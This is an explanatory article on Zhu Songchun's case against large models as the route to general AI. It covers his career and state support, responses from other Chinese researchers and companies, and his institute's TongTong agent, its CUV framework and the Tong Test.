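# Zhu Songchun's case against large models as the road to general AI

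## Who is Zhu Songchun, and who in China backs him?

Zhu Songchun (朱松纯, also written Song-Chun Zhu) is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and heads AI teaching and research at Peking University. He believes the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT will not become general AI, however much data and computing power their makers add. He thinks general AI has to start from an agent that has its own structure of thought and values and learns many tasks from little data.

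A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its makers train it on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. Researchers have observed that the prediction error falls in a regular way as the data, parameters and computing power increase, a pattern called a scaling law. The law does not establish that a low enough error would also bring general AI. In an interview with 晓静 (2026) for Tencent's technology channel, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, Zhu objected that people treat growth in these three inputs as a sufficient condition for general AI.

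General AI (AGI, 通用人工智能) usually means AI that can handle the full range of tasks a person can. Zhu's definition is stricter. According to Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu requires a system that can do an unlimited range of tasks, finds tasks for itself ("seeing what needs to be done"), and makes decisions driven by its own values. A system that did every job people gave it could still fail the last two conditions. The Chinese term is also looser than the English one. The translator of Yuan's article explains in a note that Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. So a Chinese official who promotes "general AI" may well have large language models in mind.

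An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through a robotic or simulated body. BIGAI's best-known embodied agent is TongTong (通通), a virtual child that the institute calls the first general AI agent.

### Career

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996. He worked briefly at Stanford and Ohio State before joining the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002, according to the South China Morning Post. His field was computer vision, the attempt to make machines interpret what a camera records, and in 2003 he won the Marr Prize, one of the field's main awards.

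*‘I have to do it’* (Thu Thao and Ngo, 2025) recounts that Zhu co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home town in 2004 to build large datasets for vision systems. He had closed it by 2010, convinced that massive datasets and machine learning alone could not create true intelligence. In 2012 a neural network won the contest built around ImageNet, a large image collection developed by Fei-Fei Li, and the deep learning boom began. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to his old Harvard supervisor, the mathematician David Mumford. Zhu had abandoned large datasets shortly before a major success, but his doubts predate ChatGPT by more than a decade, so rivalry with it cannot explain them.

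The US government funded a good part of this work. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, citing a November 2023 Newsweek investigation, said projects Zhu led had received at least $30 million in federal grants. McKenzie, a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, adds that $1.2 million of this came from the Department of Defense after Zhu had moved to China. Republican committee chairs opened an inquiry into the grants.

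Zhu moved to China in August 2020. When a friend asked whether he was sure, he replied, according to Thu Thao and Ngo, "They are giving me resources that I could never get in the United States." He founded BIGAI that year and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 he became the first dean of the university's new School of Intelligence Science and Technology. He also holds a chair at Tsinghua University.

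### The main talks and texts

Zhu has put his case to students, business audiences, television viewers and the AI industry. The main occasions, in order:

- 2017, an essay. Statistical models are like parrots, which repeat what they have heard, whereas AI should be like the crow, which works out how to reach its own goal. The institute recounts the essay in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*.
- Early 2024, public remarks. Zhu compared the distance between large models and general AI to the difference between climbing Everest and going to the moon, 晓静 recalls.
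- 11 January 2025, the Guanghua New Year Forum at Peking University. The race for general AI is also a struggle over who tells the story, and China needs "independence of thought" instead of the American formula of big data, big computing power and large models.
- 2025, the book *为机器立心* ("Giving machines a heart"; the word 心 covers both heart and mind). A large model is a "brain in a vat", able to talk but without any connection from its words to the world.
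- March 2026, an interview with Tian Wei on CGTN, China's state broadcaster in English. Most company people who speak of general AI use the term to raise money, Zhu argued, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*.
- 19 July 2026, the "Thinkers Forum" of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington has driven the AI boom, and China should return to first principles and build agents that act from inner values.

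The July talk was his first appearance at the conference since 2019. In the text, carried by the news portal NetEase (网易, *朱松纯两万字演讲*, 2026), he presents that summer's turmoil in technology shares as confirmation of the doubts he had voiced at Guanghua eighteen months earlier. Because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, a fall gives some support to his claim of a bubble but very little to his claim about what large models can become.

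### The state and the universities

BIGAI is a non-profit institute that Beijing's municipal government set up in 2020 with the backing of the national ministries of science and of education. In a study of the institute, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) count some 30 leading scientists among its early recruits, all educated at top American or British research universities. Their one-page digest, *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, describes premises for a staff of 1,000 and calls BIGAI the only Chinese laboratory devoted solely to general AI. Its funding is harder to establish, but Thu Thao and Ngo cite a figure that people close to Zhu gave the Guardian, of several hundred million dollars for research over five years.

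BIGAI is open about its state role. Its 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI"), lists three things as original to the institute: the philosophy of giving machines a heart, the method of "small data, big task", and an organisation along the lines of the "new national system", the Party's term for mobilising ministries, universities and firms behind one goal. In 2023 the science ministry approved a national key laboratory, directed by Zhu, that BIGAI shares with Peking University. In 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, named Zhu a National Model Worker. Beijing's government has also mentioned TongTong in its annual work report, though the brochure gives the year as 2024 on one page and 2025 on two others.

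Since 2023 Zhu has also sat on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national political advisory body whose members submit proposals but do not pass laws. According to *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, a roundup from the newsletter ChinaTalk, he proposed when the new committee opened on 4 March 2023 that China give general AI the status of a present-day "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The phrase refers to the Mao-era programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite, and the comparison carries great weight with Chinese officials. In another proposal to the same body, which Thu Thao and Ngo cite from Newsweek, he called advanced AI the commanding heights of international competition for the next 10 to 20 years.

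On 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, the city of Beijing announced measures to promote general AI, as described in China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). One item calls for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which is close to Zhu's own programme. But the other measures Johnson lists in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) include shared computing power across several clouds, open datasets for training, and money for research on large-model algorithms. The official English text from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) opens with the supply of computing power. The city was backing both Zhu's route and the one he opposes in the same document. National policy leans further towards large models. In June 2025, Johnson reports, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate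 the rollout of general and industry-specific large models in manufacturing. Zhu has generous official support, but the state is hedging, and its support doesn't show that officials accept his verdict on large models.

The universities give Zhu a supply of students, which may last longer than a grant. In 2021 he set up an experimental undergraduate class in general AI, known as the Tong Class (通班), at both Peking and Tsinghua universities. The Peking branch mixes the sciences with the humanities, and the Tsinghua branch sits in the automation department. A doctoral scheme followed in 2023, with the education ministry's support, in which BIGAI and leading universities across the country jointly supervise students. Zhu told the state broadcaster CCTV in July 2026 that the class now draws some of the best performers in the national entrance examination and that he no longer has to persuade anyone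 to join. IT之家's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026) reports his remarks. This is his account of his own programme, but admission to either university is among the most competitive in China, so the pool of students is certainly strong.

### Companies and investors

BIGAI has started to turn its ideas into businesses. A recent example is Tongxin Zhineng (通芯智能), a chip designer founded in April 2026, which Zhu initiated and BIGAI incubated. In November it announced that it had raised several hundred million yuan in its first two rounds. 钛媒体's *通芯智能已完成数亿元融资，首款AGI芯片计划12月开展原型验证* (2026) names a Tsinghua alumni fund, BIGAI itself and the AI company DMAI (暗物智能) among the investors. BIGAI's brochure presents DMAI alongside its own ventures, so some of the money comes from organisations linked to Zhu.

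The company has no chip yet. It planned to begin testing a prototype on reprogrammable hardware in early December 2026, and the new money is mainly for design work before manufacture. According to 网易's admiring article *龙芯、海光老兵集结，通研院孵化的AGI芯片公司浮出水面！半年连融数亿元* (2026), the design adds dedicated circuits for reasoning about logic, causes and values, and it will also run today's mainstream models. An investor can therefore back the chip without believing large models are a dead end.

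BIGAI's customers include state-owned firms. Its brochure lists demonstration projects with China Southern Power Grid, China Tower and China Telecom, and reports gains using the institute's own figures. The institute also invites backers of an AGI chip to help create the next technology giant with a market value of a trillion. That invitation seems at odds with Zhu's complaint to 晓静 that the AI industry books the future value of immature technology far too early.

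### The press

Much of the Chinese coverage accepts BIGAI's descriptions without question. When the institute showed a robot version of TongTong in August 2026, the *China Science Daily* reporter 韩 (2026), in *通小宇”“通像”亮相 通用智能体从虚拟仿真走入真实世界*, repeated the label "world's first" general agent without attribution, relayed the developers' explanations and used photographs supplied by BIGAI. Two months earlier, the same newspaper had printed an article by Zhu.

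*China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) appeared in Caixin, one of China's most respected business publications, but it is a commentary with no author named at the top and can't be taken as Caixin's own judgement of Zhu's research. The opening asserts that leading academics and companies are "quietly abandoning" scaling laws. According to the machine-written digest that Caixin attaches, the piece then praises a Shanghai incubator that BIGAI co-founded in August 2025, names the start-ups in it and draws on the views of its general manager.

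晓静 is more sceptical. Her long interview lets Zhu explain his views in detail, but she attributes the claim that TongTong matches a child of five or six to the team's own measure. She also notes that both Zhu and the large-model companies have interests at stake. Because TongTong still has no working business model, she asks whether his route reflects foresight or is an unproven academic bet.

The clearest example of how BIGAI's publicity works is an article carrying the name of *Science*. BIGAI announced on its website that the journal had "reported" a Chinese breakthrough in general AI, in a feature of 28 March 2025 called "AI gets a mind of its own". The feature presents TongTong as the world's first AGI agent and quotes no critic. At the end of the Chinese text, BIGAI adds in brackets that the article was supported by BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence,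 both of which Zhu runs. BIGAI does not specify what the support was, but an article supported by its own subject is promotion, whatever journal it appears in. The English version lower on the same page omits this note.

Later mentions of the feature omit the disclosure. BIGAI's 2026 brochure lists it as a special report by *Science*, next to the Guardian's long article of September 2025, and doesn't mention any support. 晓静 writes that *Science* "reported" on the team's work. Thu Thao and Ngo quote a sentence about Chinese philosophy from the feature as something Zhu "once told Science magazine".

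## Why does he say larger models will not become general AI, and what do others in China reply?

Zhu told 晓静 that he has argued since the winter of 2022–23, when the excitement over ChatGPT began, that language models would not lead naturally to general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also records his comparison of this approach to climbing Everest to reach the moon. Each step brings the climber slightly closer, but the climber will never arrive, because the rest of the journey takes a rocket. The comparison explains Zhu's view but gives someone who expects larger models to reach general AI no reason to change their mind.

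Zhu's argument consists of five claims, some much better than others. He told 晓静 that large models are useful tools for chat, writing and help with code, but that their value to industry is a separate question from whether they lead to general AI.

### Claim 1: large models only match statistical patterns

In his July 2026 speech, which 网易 carried, Zhu described the large language model as a tool for statistical pattern matching. He argued that it works with the probabilities of word sequences and has no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of cause and effect. The concern about cause and effect is serious. Someone who knew only that a falling barometer comes before a storm could predict storms quite well, but would not know that pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather.

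But the training task alone doesn't show what a network learns in order to do it well. For example, a model may have to work through an unfamiliar proof to predict its last line. Hannas and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks that models already reason when they predict the next symbol and that the brain may well learn by prediction too.

Training now also involves more than predicting text. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded the model company Zhipu, described his team's work in a January 2026 talk, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model could not write a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a one-sentence request. The team collected many programming environments and had the model practise in them, with rewards based on whether its work passed a check. A model trained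 this way learns from the results of its own actions, which is the kind of evidence that separates causes from correlations.

Mathematics is the clearest test of Zhu's claim. Hannas and colleagues quote an earlier statement in which he listed a lack of "causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities" among the reasons large models cannot lead to general AI. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The models had no existing proof to copy. Their proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models.

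Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, and the model reached the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

Zhu was wrong about mathematical reasoning. It is less clear what he means by causal understanding. If he means the ability to work out what follows when something changes, the physics results count against him. He may instead mean an inner quality that a model could lack even when all its answers are right. In that case, no test score can settle the question, but his claim also doesn't predict anything about what larger models will be able to do.

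### Claim 2: a large model is a brain in a vat

In his 2025 book, Zhu compared large models to the brain in a vat, a philosophical thought experiment in which a brain is kept alive while a computer feeds it signals. The brain has experiences but no contact with the things they seem to be about.

Yuxi Ma, Chi Zhang and Zhu published *Brain in a Vat* in July 2023, a few months after GPT-4 was released. The paper mainly reviews other people's tests of large models, both exams written for humans and benchmarks for particular abilities, and concludes that the usual methods overstated what the models could do. It then argues that general AI needs the "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. On this view, handling real objects and learning by trial and error produce sturdier concepts than passive input does.

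This was a reasonable warning about the evidence of 2023, because a model can score well on an exam without much ability if the questions were in its training data. That doesn't explain the results of autumn 2026, because Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems and nobody had proved the conjecture before. Those results also show that a system can advance very far in mathematics and theoretical physics without ever handling a physical object.

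Developers have also been giving models more contact with the world. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua AI researcher not affiliated with Zhu Songchun's institute, leads a team that trained a system called Motus2 on about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people and more than 100 hours of robot movements. The system lets a robot simulate the consequences of an action before taking it, according to the machine-written digest of 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026). A "world model" is a system that can predict how its surroundings will change. Zhu Jun's team divides progress towards a general world model into five levels and thinks current systems have reached the first three.

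Zhu has a point about the physical world, where robots still lag. According to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局* (2026), Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI is poor generalisation, meaning robots cope badly with situations unlike those they trained on. The article adds that Unitree is developing its own models to fix this. But Motus2 is an attempt to overcome this weakness by learning from a great deal of data, the method Zhu thinks cannot work.

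### Claim 3: more training cannot overcome the wrong architecture

"Architecture" here means the basic design of a mind or a network, as opposed to what it has learned. Zhu told 晓静 in July 2026 that different species have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data and training will give a species abilities beyond the limits of its architecture. He compared scaling to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance. The student may do well in the exam but won't acquire general ability without building a structure of knowledge and a way of thinking.

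He is right that design matters, and the people who build large models agree. At the same January event as Tang, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. Yang argued that the important difference is on long texts, where the transformer makes much smaller prediction errors. Moonshot has since changed the transformer design, and according to ChinaTalk, its newer version runs six to ten times faster and does better on long tasks.

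It is hard for Zhu to show where the limit of this family of designs lies. His comparison with species sounds convincing because a chimpanzee will not prove a theorem however long someone trains it. But he listed both mathematical reasoning and a cognitive architecture among the things large models lacked, and the models then acquired mathematical reasoning without adopting the architecture he recommends. There may still be a limit, but he has misplaced it at least once.

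Evidence about the causes of recent progress supports both sides. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main cause of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

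*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports a related trend in open models. The best "capability density", roughly how much a model can do for its number of parameters, doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier with about one-eleventh of the parameters.

This supports Zhu against anyone who thinks only size matters, but it also weakens his case, because these gains came within the large-model route. Zhu sorts innovation into five layers, from top to bottom: philosophy, mathematical framework, model, algorithm and execution. He complains that the industry works mostly on the bottom two. If Kaplan is right, work on algorithms was enough to produce most of the recent progress. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so finding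 better algorithms still depends on a lot of it.

### Claim 4: large models do not meet the definition of general AI

Zhu says a general AI must be able to perform unlimited tasks, generate its own tasks and have its own values. These criteria have changed little since the 2023 paper, which also required a model of the world. In July 2026 he told 晓静 more specifically that a general AI must adjust its plans to feedback and know what it should and shouldn't do, and that a system that only answers outside instructions does not qualify.

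The demand for unlimited tasks is the easiest to test, at least if it means that nobody fixed the list of tasks in advance. Zhu calls the large-model method "big data, small task". That label made sense for programs trained only to recognise faces or translate sentences, but it fits much less well when one model can write software, hold a conversation and solve research problems in physics.

The evidence on self-generated tasks is more mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 can take two or three hundred steps with software tools on a single job, deciding what to do next as it goes. But a person still chooses the job, and Zhu wants the system to choose that too, for its own reasons.

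To this extent, his claim rests on how he defines general AI rather than on evidence. He may define the term as he likes, but his definition gives no reason to expect large models to stop improving. An employer deciding whether to use one would hardly care whether it met the definition.

Zhu also told 晓静 that without stable representations of the world, causal mechanisms, goals and values, a model's abilities will not carry over reliably to open environments. This prediction is a much better claim than the definition because it could turn out to be false. Someone could test it by comparing agents that have such representations with agents that lack them on the same unfamiliar tasks.

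Zhu himself has sometimes been less strict. He told Yuan that general AI "does not follow a singular path", and although he advocates small data, he counted the massive data that China's population provides for training models among the country's advantages.

### Claim 5: America's AI story keeps the belief in scaling alive

In January 2025 Zhu told Yuan that the United States promotes a story in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that no other country can overcome. He said other countries lose confidence and invest cautiously, while their capital flows to America.

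In a fuller account by July 2026, he argued that the idea that scale will produce general AI serves Silicon Valley's need for funding, Wall Street's need for a story about growth, and Washington's need for a strategic advantage over China. He said Chinese conferences then invite American experts to repeat the idea, which he called a backflow of information. In the text that 网易 carried, he also argued that Washington tolerates the AI bubble because the data centres, power grids, chip plants and talent will remain in America after it bursts, as fibre-optic cable did after the dot-com crash.

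None of this shows whether the belief is true, because people can have selfish reasons for saying something correct. Motives are a reason to distrust a company's predictions about its own products, but they don't weaken a proof that a computer has checked. The same caution applies to Zhu, whose institute gains if China funds another route. There is also a tension in his account, because if large models are a dead end, the data centres that America gets to keep are worth much less.

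Whether AI is a bubble is a separate question from whether large models lead to general AI. Zhu told 晓静 that the income from large models does not cover the cost of training and running them. The accounts for autumn 2026 are mixed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported on 28 October that cloud revenue had doubled in a year and cloud profit had more than tripled. But it had also spent about $51 billion on investment in three months, $9 billion more than its operations brought in, and its shares fell 12%. 锦缎's *AI泡沫多空大辩论* (2026) points out that optimists and pessimists were using the same real figures.

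Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to 开森观察's *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put the company's revenue for the same quarter at $17 billion and its operating loss at $567 million, so revenue fell only slightly short of costs. The larger risk is the future spending these companies have promised. 开森观察 sees an adjustment rather than a burst bubble, because investors still believe in the technology and now want to know when it will make money.

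The boom was Chinese as well as American. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late June its market value was more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars. 字母榜's *AI开始挤泡沫* (2026) describes how its shares and those of its Chinese rival MiniMax were falling back by July. Chinese investors may have got their enthusiasm from America, as Zhu believes, but they were also buying shares in successful Chinese companies.

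At the 2026 Summer Davos forum, the economist Zhu Ning saw no contradiction in AI being both a bubble and an unprecedented revolution (Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, *朱宁：AI是史无前例的技术革命*, 2026). The internet was both, and Zhu Songchun uses the same example himself, pointing out that the companies with real technology survived the dot-com crash.

### Chinese researchers who share his doubts

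Many senior Chinese scientists agree with Zhu that language models alone are not enough. Most of them do not want what he wants instead.

Tang Jie is the most useful comparison because he builds large models. Hannas and colleagues quote him saying that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee general AI, and that models need to be embodied in the world. In January 2026 he still planned to keep scaling, but he also wanted new architectures, better memory, continued learning after training, and a way to combine sight, sound and touch as people do. That list overlaps a good deal with Zhu's complaints, but Tang treats the items on it as the next improvements to large models, and he even thinks self-awareness is worth exploring through them.

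Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, has criticised large models for wasting computing power and failing to "truly understand the physical world". He proposes combining them with physical principles and structured databases of knowledge. In his essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024), he lists software agents, robots, vehicles and links with living bodies among the directions for large models. He expects these models to spread into the areas where Zhu thinks they will fail.

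At the time of the study by Hannas and colleagues, Huang Tiejun was vice dean of the Peking University institute that Zhu heads. He also founded and used to direct the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a different organisation from BIGAI. Huang sees three paths to general AI and expects to need all of them: models trained on big data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. The academy is still working along these lines. In June 2026 it presented a model that handles several kinds of media, a "brain" for robots and a model for neuroscience, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026).

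Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is closer to Zhu in how far he wants to depart from current methods. But Zhu begins with values and a theory of the mind, while Zeng wants to copy the structure and evolution of the human brain. His group builds spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses and use their timing to carry information, as nerve cells do.

Many others in China also see shortcomings in large models. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that large models reason weakly and fail to detect their own errors. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, two directors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, think interacting with an environment would help language models develop towards general AI. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 papers by Chinese researchers and picked out 24 that deal with the models' shortcomings. They were looking for criticism, so their study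 shows that respected people hold these doubts but not how common the doubts are. The study came out in January 2025, well before the models began proving famous conjectures.

### What the companies reply

China's leading AI companies mostly avoid arguing about whether large models will become general AI. According to 晓静, they think large models may not be its final form but are the most efficient tool and the best route to a business now, and they won't lightly give up the lead they have built. That is sensible for a company, but it leaves open whether Zhu is right.

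Others in China disagree with him more directly about computing power. Zhu accepts that chips matter but objects to blaming everything on a shortage of them. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, saw the shortage as a real barrier and not just a story that Americans tell. In January 2026 he estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as his side. He said American laboratories use much of theirs for research on the next generation, while most of Alibaba's goes to serving customers.

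Yao Shunyu, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, comes closest to Zhu's complaint that China works on questions other people have set. Yao said that Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works, but few will take on a problem such as long-term memory when nobody knows whether it can be solved. He would like more people to take that kind of risk. BIGAI's work on a virtual child is an example of such a risk.

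## What is TongTong, and what has it been shown to do?

TongTong is a computer-generated figure of a girl who looks three or four years old. BIGAI's software moves the figure around a simulated home and town and holds conversations through it. According to the institute, the software also chooses its own tasks. BIGAI has published a good deal about the theory behind TongTong but very little about how well it performs.

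### The CUV framework

Zhu describes any agent by three components, C, U and V. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gives the fullest account.

U is the set of "potential functions", in practice, skills. Each skill takes in a scene and produces an output, such as the name of an object or a plan for moving an arm. A skill can be a neural network, and its parameters change as the agent learns. The number of possible skills is enormous, but only those that exceed some accuracy threshold count as active in a given agent.

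V is the set of value functions, which give the agent reasons to act. Each one covers a dimension such as health, comfort or reputation. Zhu and colleagues sort them into three tiers: the agent's own interests (V0), its dealings with other individuals (V+), and the interests of groups (V++). Two agents can hold the same values but rank them differently, so each agent has a profile that determines, for instance, whether it puts wealth before health.

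C is the cognitive architecture, which connects the other two. One module selects the values that matter now, and another selects skills that could serve them. A core then represents the scene as a "parse graph", a diagram whose nodes are objects or people and whose links are relations, such as "the pot is on the stove". The core also produces a graph of a future scene in which the selected values would be better satisfied. A task is the path from the present graph to the future one. An agent could set its own tasks this way, as Zhu's definition of general AI requires.

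To place an agent at a point in "CUV space" is to specify its architecture, skills and values at one moment. Learning changes these, so the point moves and traces a path. The paper writes the movement as an equation:

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

The left side is the rate at which the three components change, and Evo is whatever rule determines that rate from the agent's current state and the time. Learning to cook mainly changes a child's U, while starting to care about fairness changes V. Learning ends when the components stop changing. In the paper's example, a monkey's skills stop growing at the limits of its brain and body, so it will never fly, however useful that would be. Its values can also end its learning, if it sees no point in learning more once it can feed itself and reproduce.

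The equation is less informative than it looks. He and colleagues try out standard mathematical forms for Evo rather than deriving it from anything known about minds, so their results hold for any system that follows those forms, intelligent or not. In one example, a symmetric matrix governs the change, and the system converges if all the matrix's eigenvalues, which set the rates of growth or decay, are negative. That is correct, but every coordinate then shrinks to zero, which is an implausible end point for learning. They also say the system may oscillate, which is impossible with a symmetric matrix of real numbers. For now, CUV offers a way to describe agents but few predictions about them.

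### A baby crying on the floor

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a household agent would ignore a crying baby because nobody had trained it for that situation, but leaves the question open. The illustration below uses invented details and follows the steps that He and colleagues work through in a similar case, a hungry agent in a kitchen.

An agent is tidying a living room when a baby starts to cry. The agent's vision and hearing skills produce a parse graph showing that the baby is sitting on the floor, a toy is under the sofa, and the baby is reaching towards the sofa. A social skill then estimates what the baby wants. The baby could be hungry or hurt, but the reaching suggests that it most likely wants the toy.

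So far the agent has no reason to do anything. Suppose its architecture now selects concern for the baby as the relevant value. The planner looks for a future scene in which the baby is calm and finds one where it is holding the toy. The agent checks the baby for injuries, fetches the toy and hands it over. If the crying continues, hunger becomes the more likely explanation, and the agent makes a new plan.

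Two other agents have the same skills and reach the same conclusion about the baby, but their values differ. One cares only about tidiness, so it fetches the same toy and puts it away in a box. The other cares only about quiet. It might leave the room and shut the door, or it might give the baby the toy because that is the fastest way to stop the noise. If it gives the baby the toy, an observer couldn't tell it from the agent that cares about the baby.

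The baby example also shows a gap in the formal account. In the paper's sequence, the agent selects its values first, then its skills, and then builds a graph of the scene. This order works for hunger, which an agent can detect before it looks around the kitchen, but not for the baby, because the agent has to notice the crying before concern can become active. In the paper's prose, the selection depends on the scene, but the formula takes only the agent's values and profile as inputs. An engineer could fix this by adding the scene to the inputs or by running the cycle continuously.

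### Small data, big task

Zhu Songchun has advocated "small data for large tasks" since 2010, according to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of his 2025 talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Dark, Beyond Deep*, a 2020 paper led by Yixin Zhu and co-written by Gao, Zhu Songchun and others, sets out the method. Instead of training a classifier for each task, the team wants a single system to develop common sense from a small amount of data and apply it to many tasks.

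They divide this common sense into five areas: what things are for, how they behave physically, what people intend, what causes what, and what people prefer. A camera doesn't record any of these directly. They hope that a system that understands why a cup holds water will also recognize that a bowl can hold it, without needing thousands of pictures of people drinking from bowls.

Children do learn from few examples, so the aim is reasonable, but BIGAI's own papers rely on more data than the slogan suggests. He and colleagues propose building parse graphs with two neural networks, both trained on "large-scale labeled datasets". *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes BIGAI's simulator, which can run dozens of copies of an environment at once so that agents collect experience faster. This is normal practice in the field, but an agent that can practise without limit is not obviously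 learning from small data. In its 2026 brochure, BIGAI says TongTong learns more efficiently than large models but gives no figures for how much data either needs.

### From a table of toys to a town

BIGAI first showed TongTong in early 2024 and demonstrated it live at a forum on general AI on 27 April that year. In his March 2026 television interview, which Geopolitechs transcribed, Zhu described how TongTong's world had grown. At first it was a table with toys, which TongTong picked up, moved and stacked. BIGAI then added a room, where TongTong could walk, dance and turn somersaults, and later a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, parents, grandparents and a younger brother called Tian Tian.

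The kindergarten came about a year and a half before the interview, which would be autumn 2024. The latest setting is a whole town. There TongTong went back and forth between different people to find out who was responsible for a cat that had apparently scratched a woman (the English transcript is garbled here). Beyond the physical skills needed to stack toys, this task requires an agent to question people and put their answers together. Zhu gave no version numbers, so it's unclear from his account which of these steps belonged to version 2.0.

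BIGAI released TongTong 3.0 on 29 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing (He, 2026, *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, *Science and Technology Daily*). The institute said that TongTong could now follow complex instructions, plan its own actions and express consistent values through a long conversation. Fan Lifeng, a BIGAI researcher, said that its learning system sets learning tasks for its modules. TongTong can then search the web, read books or watch videos for the knowledge it needs.

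Wu Yu, an engineer at the institute, also claimed that TongTong avoids the "hallucinations" (confident false statements) of large models because it displays its whole reasoning process. Displaying the reasoning helps people find mistakes but doesn't prevent them, because any step can start from a false premise. To support the claim, BIGAI would need to publish error rates for TongTong and for large models on the same questions, and the report of the launch contains no such rates.

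The "Tong Brain" (通脑) is BIGAI's attempt to bring this work to robots. According to the brochure, one part makes decisions and another controls movement. The robot is supposed to interpret a scene, remember it, choose an action in line with its values and carry it out. The Zhongguancun Forum named the Tong Brain one of its major achievements on the day version 3.0 came out. In August, BIGAI showed a robot version of TongTong.

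BIGAI's most striking robot result comes from OmniXtreme, a system separate from TongTong. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) reports that OmniXtreme lets humanoid robots perform backflips and martial arts kicks with a single algorithm. The robots do these moves on command, so the result shows impressive physical control but not an ability to choose their own tasks.

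### The Tong Test

BIGAI measures TongTong with a test it designed itself. Peng and colleagues define a task as a change from one set of world states to another, for example from any state in which a cup is empty to any in which it is full. The software can combine objects, people and conditions into an unlimited number of new tasks. It creates new scenes for each test, so an agent can't succeed by memorising old ones.

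The test covers five fields of ability: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, movement, and learning. Each has five levels, which the team based on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the history of AI. Values also have five levels, which go from physical needs and survival, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group.

An agent gets six scores, which are the highest levels it reaches in each of the five abilities and in values. Cleaning a table, for instance, might need level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. C, the architecture, is not scored separately, although Zhu thinks large models lack it.

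To test values, the examiner gives no instructions. In one scene, a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table, and the examiner takes an agent's moving it to safety as showing that the agent values safety. This is a clever way to test whether an agent acts without being told to, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent acts. An agent might move the cup because it likes tidy tables or because its training included a lot of cups, just as the agent that wanted quiet might give the baby its toy. Examiners could separate these explanations by varying the scene, for example by putting the cup in the middle of the table, where it is untidy but harmless.

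A single number for values also discards information that matters in the theory. Two agents could both reach the highest level and still disagree about whether to put one person's health before the wealth of the group. They would have different profiles in CUV but the same value score.

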